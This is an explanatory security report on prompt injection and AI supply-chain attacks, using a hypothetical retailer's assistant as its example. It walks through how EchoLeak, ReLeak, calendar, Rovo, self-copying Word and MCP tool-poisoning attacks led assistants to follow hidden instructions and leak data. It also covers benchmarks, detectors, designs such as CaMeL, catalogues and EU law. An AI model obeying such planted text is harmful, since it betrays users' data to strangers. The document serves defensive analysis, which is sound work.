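Web developers have already solved a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. Websites often build database commands, written in the language SQL, that include text a visitor typed. In an attack, the visitor types part of a command and the database runs it. Developers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs the text.

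David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it is dangerous to expect a similar fix for prompt injection on the basis of this history, because a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens before it. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden line from the candidate telling the model to approve it, the model receives both requests as the same kind of input.

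Labeling retrieved passages gives only partial protection. The retailer could put "customer email, do not obey" in front of each one, and a well-trained model would follow that label most of the time. But the label is also text in the prompt, and an attacker can write an email that leads the model to ignore it.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less access can trick into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Based on how current models work, he sees a good chance that designers can only make attacks less likely and less harmful.

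### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, is a RAG system whose knowledge base includes an employee's mailbox, files and chat messages. Only employees can use it, so a threat model limited to the interface would have listed no outside attackers.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The researchers wrote the email to match many common workplace questions and sent it to an employee's mailbox, where Copilot could search it. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, such as the company's rules on leave, the search retrieved the email and Copilot placed it in the model's input next to internal documents.

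The model then followed the instructions in the email. It picked out sensitive information from its input and put it into a web address in its answer. The employee's app loaded that address automatically, as it would for a picture, which sent the information to the researchers' server.

| Step | Trust boundary crossed | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the mailbox that Copilot searches | From outside the company into its own data | Ordinary email filtering, which looks for spam and malware |
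| Copilot retrieves the email for an unrelated question | From a stranger's text into the same input as internal documents | A classifier meant to detect prompt injection |
| The model follows the email | From a stranger's authority to the employee's | The model's own training |
| The answer contains an outside address carrying company data | From the model's output to the employee's app | A filter that removes outside links |
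| The app loads the address | From the company to the attacker's server | A list of approved domains, which included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses |

Ravia calls the third step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that "prompt injection" is too broad to design a defence around. His employer sells a product that guards against scope violations, which gives him a reason to promote the term, but the term does identify the step where the stranger gains the employee's access. The later steps served to get the data out.

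The attack was "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question. The email also kept Copilot from naming it as a source, so the employee had little reason to suspect it. According to Ravia, no setting a company's administrators could change would have prevented the attack.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It began the work in the spring, finished in May, and disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

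Severity ratings for EchoLeak depend on where the rater draws the trust boundary. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST. Both rate the attack as easy and say that it needs no account and no action by the user. But Microsoft judged that it reached beyond the vulnerable component into something under separate protection, and NIST did not. Microsoft also assumed that the attack could alter some data. Microsoft's view of the trust boundary fits the attack better, because an email with no access of its own gained the employee's access.

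With EchoLeak, a criminal could have stolen data from a widely used AI product by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production AI system, which is too strong because only researchers are known to have used it.

The attack would be simpler against the retailer because its assistant can send emails by itself. Copilot could not, so EchoLeak needed the link and the automatic loading. An email that caused the retailer's assistant to send order records to an outside address would avoid both the link filter and the list of approved domains.

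### The same pattern in 2026

Researchers found the same weakness in several products the following year, with different places to hide the instructions and different results.

| Product | Where the instructions were | What the attack did | Status when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini, January | A calendar invitation | Copied private meetings into a new event that the attacker could often read | Fixed |
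| Atlassian Rovo, summer | An uploaded file | Sent internal tickets and documents to an outside address | Not fixed |
| Copilot in Word, July | A shared document | Altered a new document and copied the instructions into it | Not fixed |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (ReLeak), December | An email | Sent internal data out by any of three routes | Fixed |

The calendar attack shows why watching for outside links isn't enough. As The Hacker News reports, the security company Miggo sent an invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini gave a harmless answer and also wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new event. Many companies' calendar settings would have let the attacker read that event. Gemini used an ordinary calendar function, so there was no suspicious address to block.

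Rovo is an assistant for Atlassian's project-tracking and document software. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security company PromptArmor, found that when an administrator turns off Rovo's web search, Rovo can still use a separate tool to open web addresses. A threat model that considers only the search setting might therefore wrongly say that Rovo has no web access. The attack used that tool and needed no one's approval. Its instructions could come from an uploaded file or a customer's support ticket. PromptArmor told Atlassian in May and published more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

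### A document that copies its own instructions

The attack on Word is harder to clean up because it spreads. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), by the researcher Håkon Måløy, gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a hacked website and uses it as source material for a financial report. Instructions hidden in the analysis make Copilot change figures in the report and copy the instructions into it. When a colleague uses that report for another one, the same thing happens, even if the original analysis has been deleted.

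This is a problem for any defence that relies on who saved a document, such as the retailer's rule of answering price and policy questions only from approved wiki pages. An employee who drafted a page with an assistant's help could approve it without noticing hidden instructions copied from a supplier's document. The retailer should check each page for hidden text before approving it, and record which documents the assistant used to write it.

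Microsoft tried twice to stop the attack. In April it introduced a new way of editing with Copilot, which blocked Måløy's original wording. On 9 April he confirmed this and got the attack to work with a different task. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack with the even newer GPT-5.6. He published a description of the attack on 28 July, 144 days after his first report, but did not release the instructions he had used.

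### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, reported three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an email again supplied the instructions, and the detector again failed to stop them. The data left through an image that Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched, through files that Copilot created and Microsoft's background software then processed, or through the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. That environment was supposed to have no outside network access.

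According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the team sent its reports to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, and the fixes came between 17 September and 15 November. The researchers complained that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. The criticism is partly fair. Microsoft had closed the routes EchoLeak used, but an email could still direct the model, and each of Copilot's new abilities created another way to extract data.

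Other 2026 attacks on Copilot required the victim to click a link to Microsoft's real website that contained the attacker's instructions. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes one from January that affected the consumer version. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* covers one from June that affected the business version. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported a similar attack in which a web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when Copilot summarised the page, and changing a password would not remove them. Microsoft has fixed all three flaws.

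### Demonstrations and crimes

All of these were researchers' demonstrations. Cato knew of no customer affected by ReLeak, and Microsoft told Aim Security that EchoLeak had affected none. News coverage can make such demonstrations look like real attacks. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims" in its headline, although the "hackers" were Cato's researchers.

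However, Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. This is evidence that they intend to steal data, but not that they have done so.

The lack of known thefts is somewhat reassuring for Copilot, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records. But victims would have trouble noticing an attack. A Rovo user who reopened the conversation after PromptArmor's attack saw only sensible suggestions about their tickets. The attack may also take no more than an email. A retailer estimating the risk should assume that criminals can carry out such an attack and may already be trying.

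### Instructions in tool descriptions

An agent also reads text from the people who make its tools. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A tool's maker runs a server, which sends the agent's software (the client) each tool's name, a description of what it does and the inputs it takes. The client puts this text into the model's input so that the model can decide when to use each tool.

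In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. For example, if the retailer added a courier company's parcel-tracking tool, someone who broke into the courier's server could add a sentence to the description telling the model to include the customer's address and order history with every request. The attacker doesn't have to wait for a search to retrieve the text, because the model reads it whenever the client loads the tool. A malicious chat template works much the same way, but it comes with the model.

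In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied STRIDE to five parts of an MCP system and found 57 threats. They scored the threats for severity, giving tool poisoning 46.5 out of 50. The score reflects their judgement, but they also tested four types of tool poisoning on seven clients. Five had no static validation, meaning they did not check a tool's description before passing it to the model.

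Asking the user to approve each action gave less protection than it seemed to. Two of the clients, Claude Desktop and Cline, displayed the data a tool was about to receive, but the user had to scroll sideways to see all of it, so stolen credentials could be out of view. Huang and colleagues also expect people who approve many requests a day to stop reading them.

They argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. In their tests, the same model was safer in some clients than in others, which shows that the client matters. But all the clients except one used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the tests can't show whether the client matters more than the model.

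To compare models, Huang and colleagues cite MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,312 malicious test cases built on 45 working servers. Of the 20 agents tested, the one using OpenAI's o1-mini did worst, with an attack success rate of 72.8%. Every agent refused fewer than 3% of the malicious requests. The models tested are older, and newer ones may do better. Huang and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them.

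A client can pin a reviewed tool description, just as the retailer can pin a model. Pinning would catch an instruction that someone later adds to the description, but not one in the data the tool returns, such as a courier's note on a parcel, because that text is different each time.

### Training models to resist

Developers train models to give the user's and the developer's instructions priority over anything in a document. This training has made newer models much better at resisting injected instructions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the Claude Opus 5 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), which Anthropic published in July 2026. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

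| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

According to TechFeed, the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Anthropic's own models did best on the benchmark. The outside partners make the comparison more credible, but a developer may train its models against attacks that resemble those in its own test.

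For a single attempt, Opus 5's rate was 0.2%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate for 15 attempts would be

1 − 0.998^15 ≈ 0.030, or 3.0%

The measured rate was lower, at 2.0%, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. An attacker who finds a weak spot may therefore do much better than average. Even a 0.2% success rate matters, because sending an email costs nothing. If the benchmark's attacks were typical, 1,000 malicious emails would succeed twice on average.

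Repeated attempts helped attackers more against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a different Gray Swan test, the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Reports should always state the number of attempts behind a success rate, and a threat model should consider how many attempts a real attacker would get.

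In web browsing tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is impressive, but it is too early to call the problem solved. Attackers don't choose their scenarios at random, and even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, a true failure rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about 5% of the time (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05).

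The retailer can't rely on these figures because it uses its own fine-tuned open-weight model. Fine-tuning on support tickets may have weakened the model's resistance to hidden instructions, since it rewarded the model for doing what customers' emails ask. The retailer would have to test its finished assistant, trying each attack many times.

### Detectors against attackers who adapt

A detector reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Microsoft's detector failed against EchoLeak in 2025 and against ReLeak in 2026, even though Microsoft had improved its defences in between. Ravia attributes the first failure partly to the email, which could pass for a message to the employee. Good training examples are also scarce, because an injection can concern any subject and use any tone or language. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because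 an attacker can always reword the injection.

The ReLeak researchers acted as adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to the defence. They had AI agents write malicious prompts, test them and try again. Their success shows that a determined attacker can get past the detector, but it doesn't show how often the detector stops less patient attackers.

SuperAlign, a personal website, quotes results from Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, an adaptive attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With Anthropic's extra safeguards on, the rate fell to 57.1%, which still left the attacker more likely to succeed than fail. In a restricted coding task, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, with or without the safeguards. The difference between the two settings suggests that the agent's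 task and what it can access may matter more than the safeguards.

A detector is still worth having, because failed attempts can alert the defenders. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. This works better for the retailer than for a Copilot customer, because an attacker has to experiment on the retailer's real assistant but can buy a Copilot subscription and practise in private.

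### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

If some injections will always succeed, the retailer has to decide what a successful one could do. David C endorses a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person is allowed to do. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should be able to do no more than the stranger could. The rule applies least privilege to the text as well as to the software.

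The rule suits the retailer fairly well, because customers mostly ask about their own orders. Ordinary software, not the model, has to enforce it.

| What the assistant can do | Limit | What the retailer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Only orders of the customer in the conversation | Employees can't use the same assistant to compare customers' orders |
| Send an email | Only to the address already on that customer's account | Customers can't have a receipt sent elsewhere |
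| Show links and images | Only from a short list of addresses, with no data added to them | The assistant can't link to a new courier's tracking page until someone adds it |

With these limits, a malicious email could at worst make the assistant send a customer their own order details or false information. Someone who has broken into a customer's account could still see that customer's orders, but not anyone else's.

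The same rule would make Copilot much less useful. People use it to search their emails and internal documents together, and almost every mailbox contains messages from outsiders. If Copilot lost access to internal files whenever it retrieved such a message, it could not compare a supplier's offer with the company's budget. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work, and note that Copilot may then miss relevant information.

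CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is meant to keep more of the assistant's usefulness by separating planning from reading. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's email and send it to the warehouse. One model receives only the employee's request and writes a short program with those steps. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules.

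An instruction in the supplier's email can't add a step to the program or change who receives the message, because the planning model never reads the email. The instruction can still make the other model return the wrong date. CaMeL limits the effects of false content but doesn't detect it. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where data came from and enforces fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

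This design is most limiting for tasks whose steps depend on the document. If the employee says "do whatever this email asks", the planning model can't write the program in advance, and letting it read the email would restore the vulnerability. Someone must also write rules for every tool. Strict rules will block some legitimate work, while a system that asks the user to decide each doubtful case has the approval problem that Huang and colleagues describe.

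CaMeL also assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy. It would protect a customer of the retailer from instructions in a courier's note, but if a customer asked for someone else's order, the planning model would treat that as a legitimate task. The retailer would still need the limit on order lookups, and should build it first because it takes much less work.

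## What the standard attack catalogues and European law cover

Several organisations publish lists of attacks, so the retailer's security team doesn't have to collect them from news stories. A reviewer can use such a list to check a threat model for catalogue completeness, but the check will miss any attack the list omits. The attacks described so far are a reasonable test of the best-known lists, since some of these attacks happened after the lists came out.

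### How each list is organised

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST published it in March 2025 for people who design, build, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues do not claim that their list of attacks is exhaustive, and NIST planned to update it every year.

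The capabilities are the most useful part for a threat model. For generative AI there are four:

- Query access lets an attacker send prompts, as any of the retailer's customers can.
- Resource control lets an attacker change documents that the model reads while it runs, such as the customer emails.
- Training data control lets an attacker add or change training examples, such as the old support tickets.
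- Model control lets an attacker change the weights, as the publisher of the downloaded model can.

A threat model limited to the API considers only query access.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques for people who defend AI systems. ATLAS groups the techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate goal. One tactic is persistence, which ATLAS describes as keeping a foothold, often by leaving behind poisoned training data or a manipulated model. In autumn 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to its *Updates* (2025).

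ATLAS changes much faster than NIST's list. It has moved to monthly releases, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, and MITRE has published a data file labelled July 2026. A team that had dealt with all 112 entries in autumn 2025 would still need to check regularly for new ones.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes two much shorter lists for developers and security teams, each with ten risks. It released the 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in November 2024 and its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025.

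*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain*, a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, may help the retailer most. It was approved on 12 June 2025 and divides the subject into data, models, applications and infrastructure. It covers all four twice, first for organisations that make models and then for organisations that use them. It describes each threat, its likely effects and suggested defences, and ends with advice for executives, security staff and AI engineers.

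### Seven attacks and four catalogues

In the table below, "named" means the catalogue describes the attack, and "implied" means a broader entry or a passing remark would include it. The OWASP column combines the two OWASP lists, whose entries begin with LLM and ASI.

| Attack | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted on the web for a training corpus | Named: Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Implied: Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Named: Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04) | Named: Data Poisoning |
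| Poisoned recordings of an agent at work | Implied: Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Implied: Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Implied: Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04) | Implied: Data Poisoning |
| Malicious model file | Implied: a remark on scanning model files | Named: Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) | Named: Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04) | Named: Model Serialization Attack |
| Backdoored weights | Named: Model Poisoning (NISTAML.051) | Named: Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Named: Supply Chain (LLM03) | Named: Model Weight Tampering |
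| Compromised software package | Implied: a remark on third-party dependencies | Named: AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Named: Supply Chain (LLM03) | Named: Compromised Dependencies |
| False passage in a knowledge base | Named: a paragraph under Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) | Named: RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Named: Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08) | Implied: Vector DB Injection |
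| Hidden instruction in a retrieved document | Named: Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) | Named: LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Named: Prompt Injection (LLM01), Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Named: Indirect Prompt Injection |

Every catalogue covers every attack, by name in 20 of the 28 cells and by implication in the other eight. Working through any one of them would lead the retailer's team to examine much more than the chat window.

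The Coalition for Secure AI argues that existing frameworks, including ATLAS, typically focus on deployed models and not on weaknesses introduced during development. That is hard to reconcile with the ATLAS column, which includes poisoned data, poisoned models and compromised software. The Coalition's complaint about too little attention to provenance and integrity checks, which are defences, is stronger. Readers can't easily follow up the comparison because the approved paper still has a placeholder where the reference to further material should be.

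The first row shows that an entry's wording can affect which attacks a publisher prepares for. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data*, which reproduces the ATLAS entry, describes an attacker who modifies a dataset or its labels, either through the supply chain or after gaining access to the system. A model's publisher could vet its data suppliers, secure its storage and consider the entry dealt with, even though its crawler still collected strangers' comments from travel blogs. NIST's list is more specific and describes attackers buying expired domains. The Coalition also describes attackers who post content for crawlers to find.

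### What a completed checklist can still miss

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave compromised packages out of their catalogue. They acknowledge that AI software depends on third parties like any other software, but they include only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. None of the four capabilities includes changing the software around the model. The malware in LiteLLM did not exploit machine learning and would have worked just as well in a payroll program. The restriction makes sense for a catalogue of AI attacks, but a company that used the catalogue as its whole threat model would have no entry for the proxy that holds its keys.

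Chat templates are easy to overlook for a similar reason. NIST defines model control as the ability to modify the model's parameters, and a template is not a parameter. The Coalition's entry on serialisation covers unsafe file formats such as pickle, and its defences are safer formats and signatures. A team could ban pickle files, mark the entry as addressed and still deploy Mir2k's altered template.

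ATLAS comes closer, with an entry, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND as *Manipulate AI Model*, that covers changed weights, changed architecture and malware that may run when the model is loaded. A reader still has to realise that a template can change what a model does without changing its weights.

The general entries on data poisoning can lead a team to the wrong checks for poisoned recordings. The Coalition recommends provenance records, access controls and integrity checks. Suppose a developer records its own agent browsing the web, and the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a page. All three checks would pass, because the developer knows where the recording came from, nobody broke into the storage, and the file hasn't changed since the agent made it. The developer needs to check whether the agent did something the user hadn't asked for.

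The entry Feedback Loop Exploitation fits somewhat better. It covers carefully chosen inputs that gradually shift a model during training, and the recommended defences are to look for anomalies and validate the training data. This directs the developer to the content of the recordings, but the guard models that Boisvert and colleagues tried missed nearly all of the directly poisoned recordings.

The LiteLLM case also shows a problem with standard advice about packages. The Coalition recommends updating vulnerable dependencies regularly and pinning every dependency to a version with a verified hash. Both are sensible, provided the team waits a few days before ordinary updates. For compromised dependencies, the Coalition also recommends verified builds, which would have helped against the March attack but not the October one.

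### One attack, several entries

A planted false passage and a hidden instruction can reach the retailer's assistant in the same email, but the catalogues classify them differently. MITRE D3FEND's *RAG Poisoning* gives the ATLAS definition, which covers false information, malicious instructions and false entries made to look like retrieved results. Instructions also fall under LLM Prompt Injection. NIST's list puts PoisonedRAG, the experiment with false passages, under indirect prompt injection.

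NIST's choice could mislead a team, because a false refund number contains no instruction. Vassilev and colleagues' suggested defences against indirect prompt injection include removing instructions from outside text, marking that text as untrusted and training models to respect an order of priority. Removing instructions would leave in place a passage that only gives a scammer's number. The other two defences help only if the model treats untrusted text as possibly false, as well as refusing to obey it. The retailer should therefore split the entry in two and ask separately who can give the assistant instructions and who can give it facts.

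The Coalition's closest entry to the false passage is Vector DB Injection, which covers the manipulation of vectors or their metadata and recommends access controls on vector operations. Those controls would not stop the attacker who emails the retailer, because the retailer's own indexing program creates the vector and stores it with full permission.

The same backdoor can fall under different catalogue entries depending on who is assessing it. If an outsider plants text in a public corpus and an honest company trains on it, that company has suffered data poisoning. The retailer then downloads the company's model with the backdoor in it. Vassilev and colleagues describe model poisoning as an attack by someone who controls the original model, which, read strictly, might not cover a model from a reputable publisher. The retailer needs to consider both a dishonest publisher and an honest one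 with a poisoned corpus, and checking the publisher's identity helps only against the first.

ATLAS also lists the steps of a single attack as separate techniques: poisoning a dataset, publishing it (MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*), and the supply chain compromise through which the victim takes it in. Similarly, it has separate entries for poisoning a model's weights (MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model*) and publishing the poisoned model (MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Models*). This helps investigators, who may see only one step and want to know what came before it. The retailer's defensive work is mostly at the point where it accepts the download.

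Some entries overlap without such a reason. MITRE D3FEND's *Unsafe AI Artifacts* and *AI Artifacts* both describe code that runs because a model was saved in an unsafe format. *AI Artifacts* also mentions scripts and notebooks that come with the download, so it better matches the fake Privacy Filter. A team that banned unsafe formats could tick both entries but be protected against only part of *AI Artifacts*.

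### Counting ticks

Overlaps make a percentage of completed entries a poor measure of a threat model. The index of NIST's list shows this clearly. Its section on generative AI has 20 lines under five headings, but only 13 different attacks, because an attack appears again under each harm it can cause. Prompt injection has four lines and indirect prompt injection has three. A team that had considered nothing else would have covered

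7 / 20 = 35% of the lines

2 / 13 ≈ 15% of the attacks

The index isn't entirely reliable either. It omits NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, two identifiers used in the body of the text for attacks that make a system unavailable through injected instructions. One of them covers instructions that give the model a long task before it answers. A June 2025 notice on NIST's publication page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues acknowledges an error on page x, where the index begins.

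ATLAS's numbers also need care because sources use them differently. *Data poisoning*, a page from the security company Vectra AI, uses AML.T0115 for publishing poisoned datasets, models and agent tools. The D3FEND pages have a separate number for each, including AML.T0104 for tools. MITRE may have merged the entries in a later release, but the pages don't confirm this. A threat model should record each entry's name and release, because a number alone could become useless within a year.

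MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers tools on code-sharing sites, package registries and remote servers, so it includes the courier's parcel tracker if someone has planted an instruction in its description. The entry mainly covers tools that attackers publish themselves. If attackers broke into the courier's server, the supply chain entry would fit better. An older copy of ATLAS kept by MISP, a project for sharing information about threats, divides that entry into hardware, software, data and models.

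D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, links attacks to defences through the files, processes and other objects that both affect. Its pages for the ATLAS entries above list no such objects, so it doesn't yet link them to defences. ATLAS has its own mitigations, 26 of them in autumn 2025, and Cunningham and Dotter report that a project with sixteen companies helped to add more than ten.

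ATLAS also lets users filter techniques by maturity, or how much evidence there is that they work. The "feasible" level covers techniques shown to work in research. A team with little time could reasonably start with the techniques that criminals already use, but if it never returned to the rest, it could miss attacks like the pretraining backdoor, which researchers have demonstrated but nobody is known to have carried out. MITRE's first practical exercises also began with scenarios close to the interface, including prompt injection against a company chatbot.

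### Attacks to add to the retailer's list

The catalogues include threats that the retailer would miss if it worked only from the recent incidents. One is a change to the mixture weights, which set how often each kind of text is used in training. In the Coalition's example, 80% of the training text comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An insider who raised the forum share to 20% would quadruple the use of forum text without adding any documents. Any comments planted in that text would also be used four times as often, although repeated copies may be less effective than new ones. Dataset hashes wouldn't reveal the change, so the Coalition recommends protecting the record of the weights too.

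An insider could also tamper with a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The Coalition describes someone who alters a recent checkpoint and then forces training to restart from it. To prevent this, the developer would have to sign each checkpoint and verify it before continuing, even if the data is clean and the training program is unaltered.

If nobody can reproduce a model's test results, an attacker can submit false results to get a malicious model approved. The retailer should keep its test questions, settings and outputs, and have someone other than the model's supplier run the final test.

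For the support assistant, caches may be the most urgent addition. A cache stores answers so that the system can reuse them for similar questions. Suppose a customer asks for the refund number while the attacker's email is in the knowledge base, and the system caches the false answer. Deleting the email would not delete the cached answer, so later customers could still receive the scammer's number. The retailer's table of components has no row for a cache. If the proxy or the website uses one, the team should add a row for it, record which documents each stored answer relied on, and clear the affected answers whenever it removes a document.

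The Coalition also lists the embedding model, which turns text into vectors. The retailer probably downloaded that from somebody else too. A poisoned embedding model could rank the wrong passages first for certain questions, even if every document in the wiki was accurate.

### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

All of these catalogues are voluntary. The EU AI Act, by contrast, imposes security duties, and the strictest ones apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 15(5) requires such a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its safeguards must address:

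- attacks on the training dataset, which the Act calls data poisoning
- attacks on pretrained components used in training, which it calls model poisoning
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Planted web text, poisoned recordings and backdoored weights fit the list well. A compromised package isn't on it, but using one to steal keys or change answers would count as exploiting the system's vulnerabilities under the general requirement.

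The Act does not name hidden instructions in retrieved text. They could count as inputs designed to make the model err, but the Act's example of that category is adversarial examples, which usually means inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. A model that follows instructions in a stranger's email has arguably made a different kind of mistake. The Act's general requirement is a firmer basis for covering such instructions, because the stranger has changed the system's output by exploiting a weakness. The same argument covers a false passage in a retrieved document, which falls outside the Act's description of data poisoning because it isn't training data. A provider that treated the article's list of attacks as complete would be reading the article too narrowly.

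The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The retailer would be the provider of its own assistant, but an assistant that answers questions about parcels is unlikely to be high-risk. A system that filters job applications is generally high-risk, so Article 15(5) should cover attacks such as the hidden line in a CV, which David C used to explain prompt injection.

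An employer that buys such a system is a deployer and has lighter duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. None of these duties clearly requires the employer to check CVs for hidden text, so the provider would be wise to build that check into the product or include it in the instructions.

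The EU AI Act also leaves a gap for open-source components. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. Those who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A volunteer who maintains an open-source package therefore doesn't have to sign such an agreement, and the provider must do its own checks on the package.

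These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### Duties for the largest models

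Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must test the model against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

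The article does not mention data poisoning or hidden instructions. The required testing could cover both if they contributed to a systemic risk, but the duty concerns risks on the scale of the whole EU market. The theft of one retailer's order records is far smaller than that.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet the obligation. Its security commitment is mainly about keeping others from stealing or releasing the weights. Its measures against insiders also include checking training data for signs of tampering, so the Code is more specific than Article 55 about training data. These checks protect the data more directly against insiders than against outsiders who plant text online, for example in blog comments.

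The commitment is of limited use to a company that downloads its model, because it lasts only until the provider makes the weights public. After that, nobody has a duty under this part of the Code to protect the copy on Hugging Face or to warn the retailer about an altered upload, so the retailer has to do its own pinning and checking.

System cards can supply some of the missing evidence, but a buyer has to read them with a particular attack route in mind. The injection results in the card for Claude Opus 5 are useful to someone whose agent reads email, but they don't show whether a stranger's text entered the training corpus. The card's figures for OpenAI's models don't replace OpenAI's own account. Before choosing a model, the retailer should separately ask the model's publisher how it screened the pretraining data, who could change the post-training data, and how it checked the finished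 weights for tampering.

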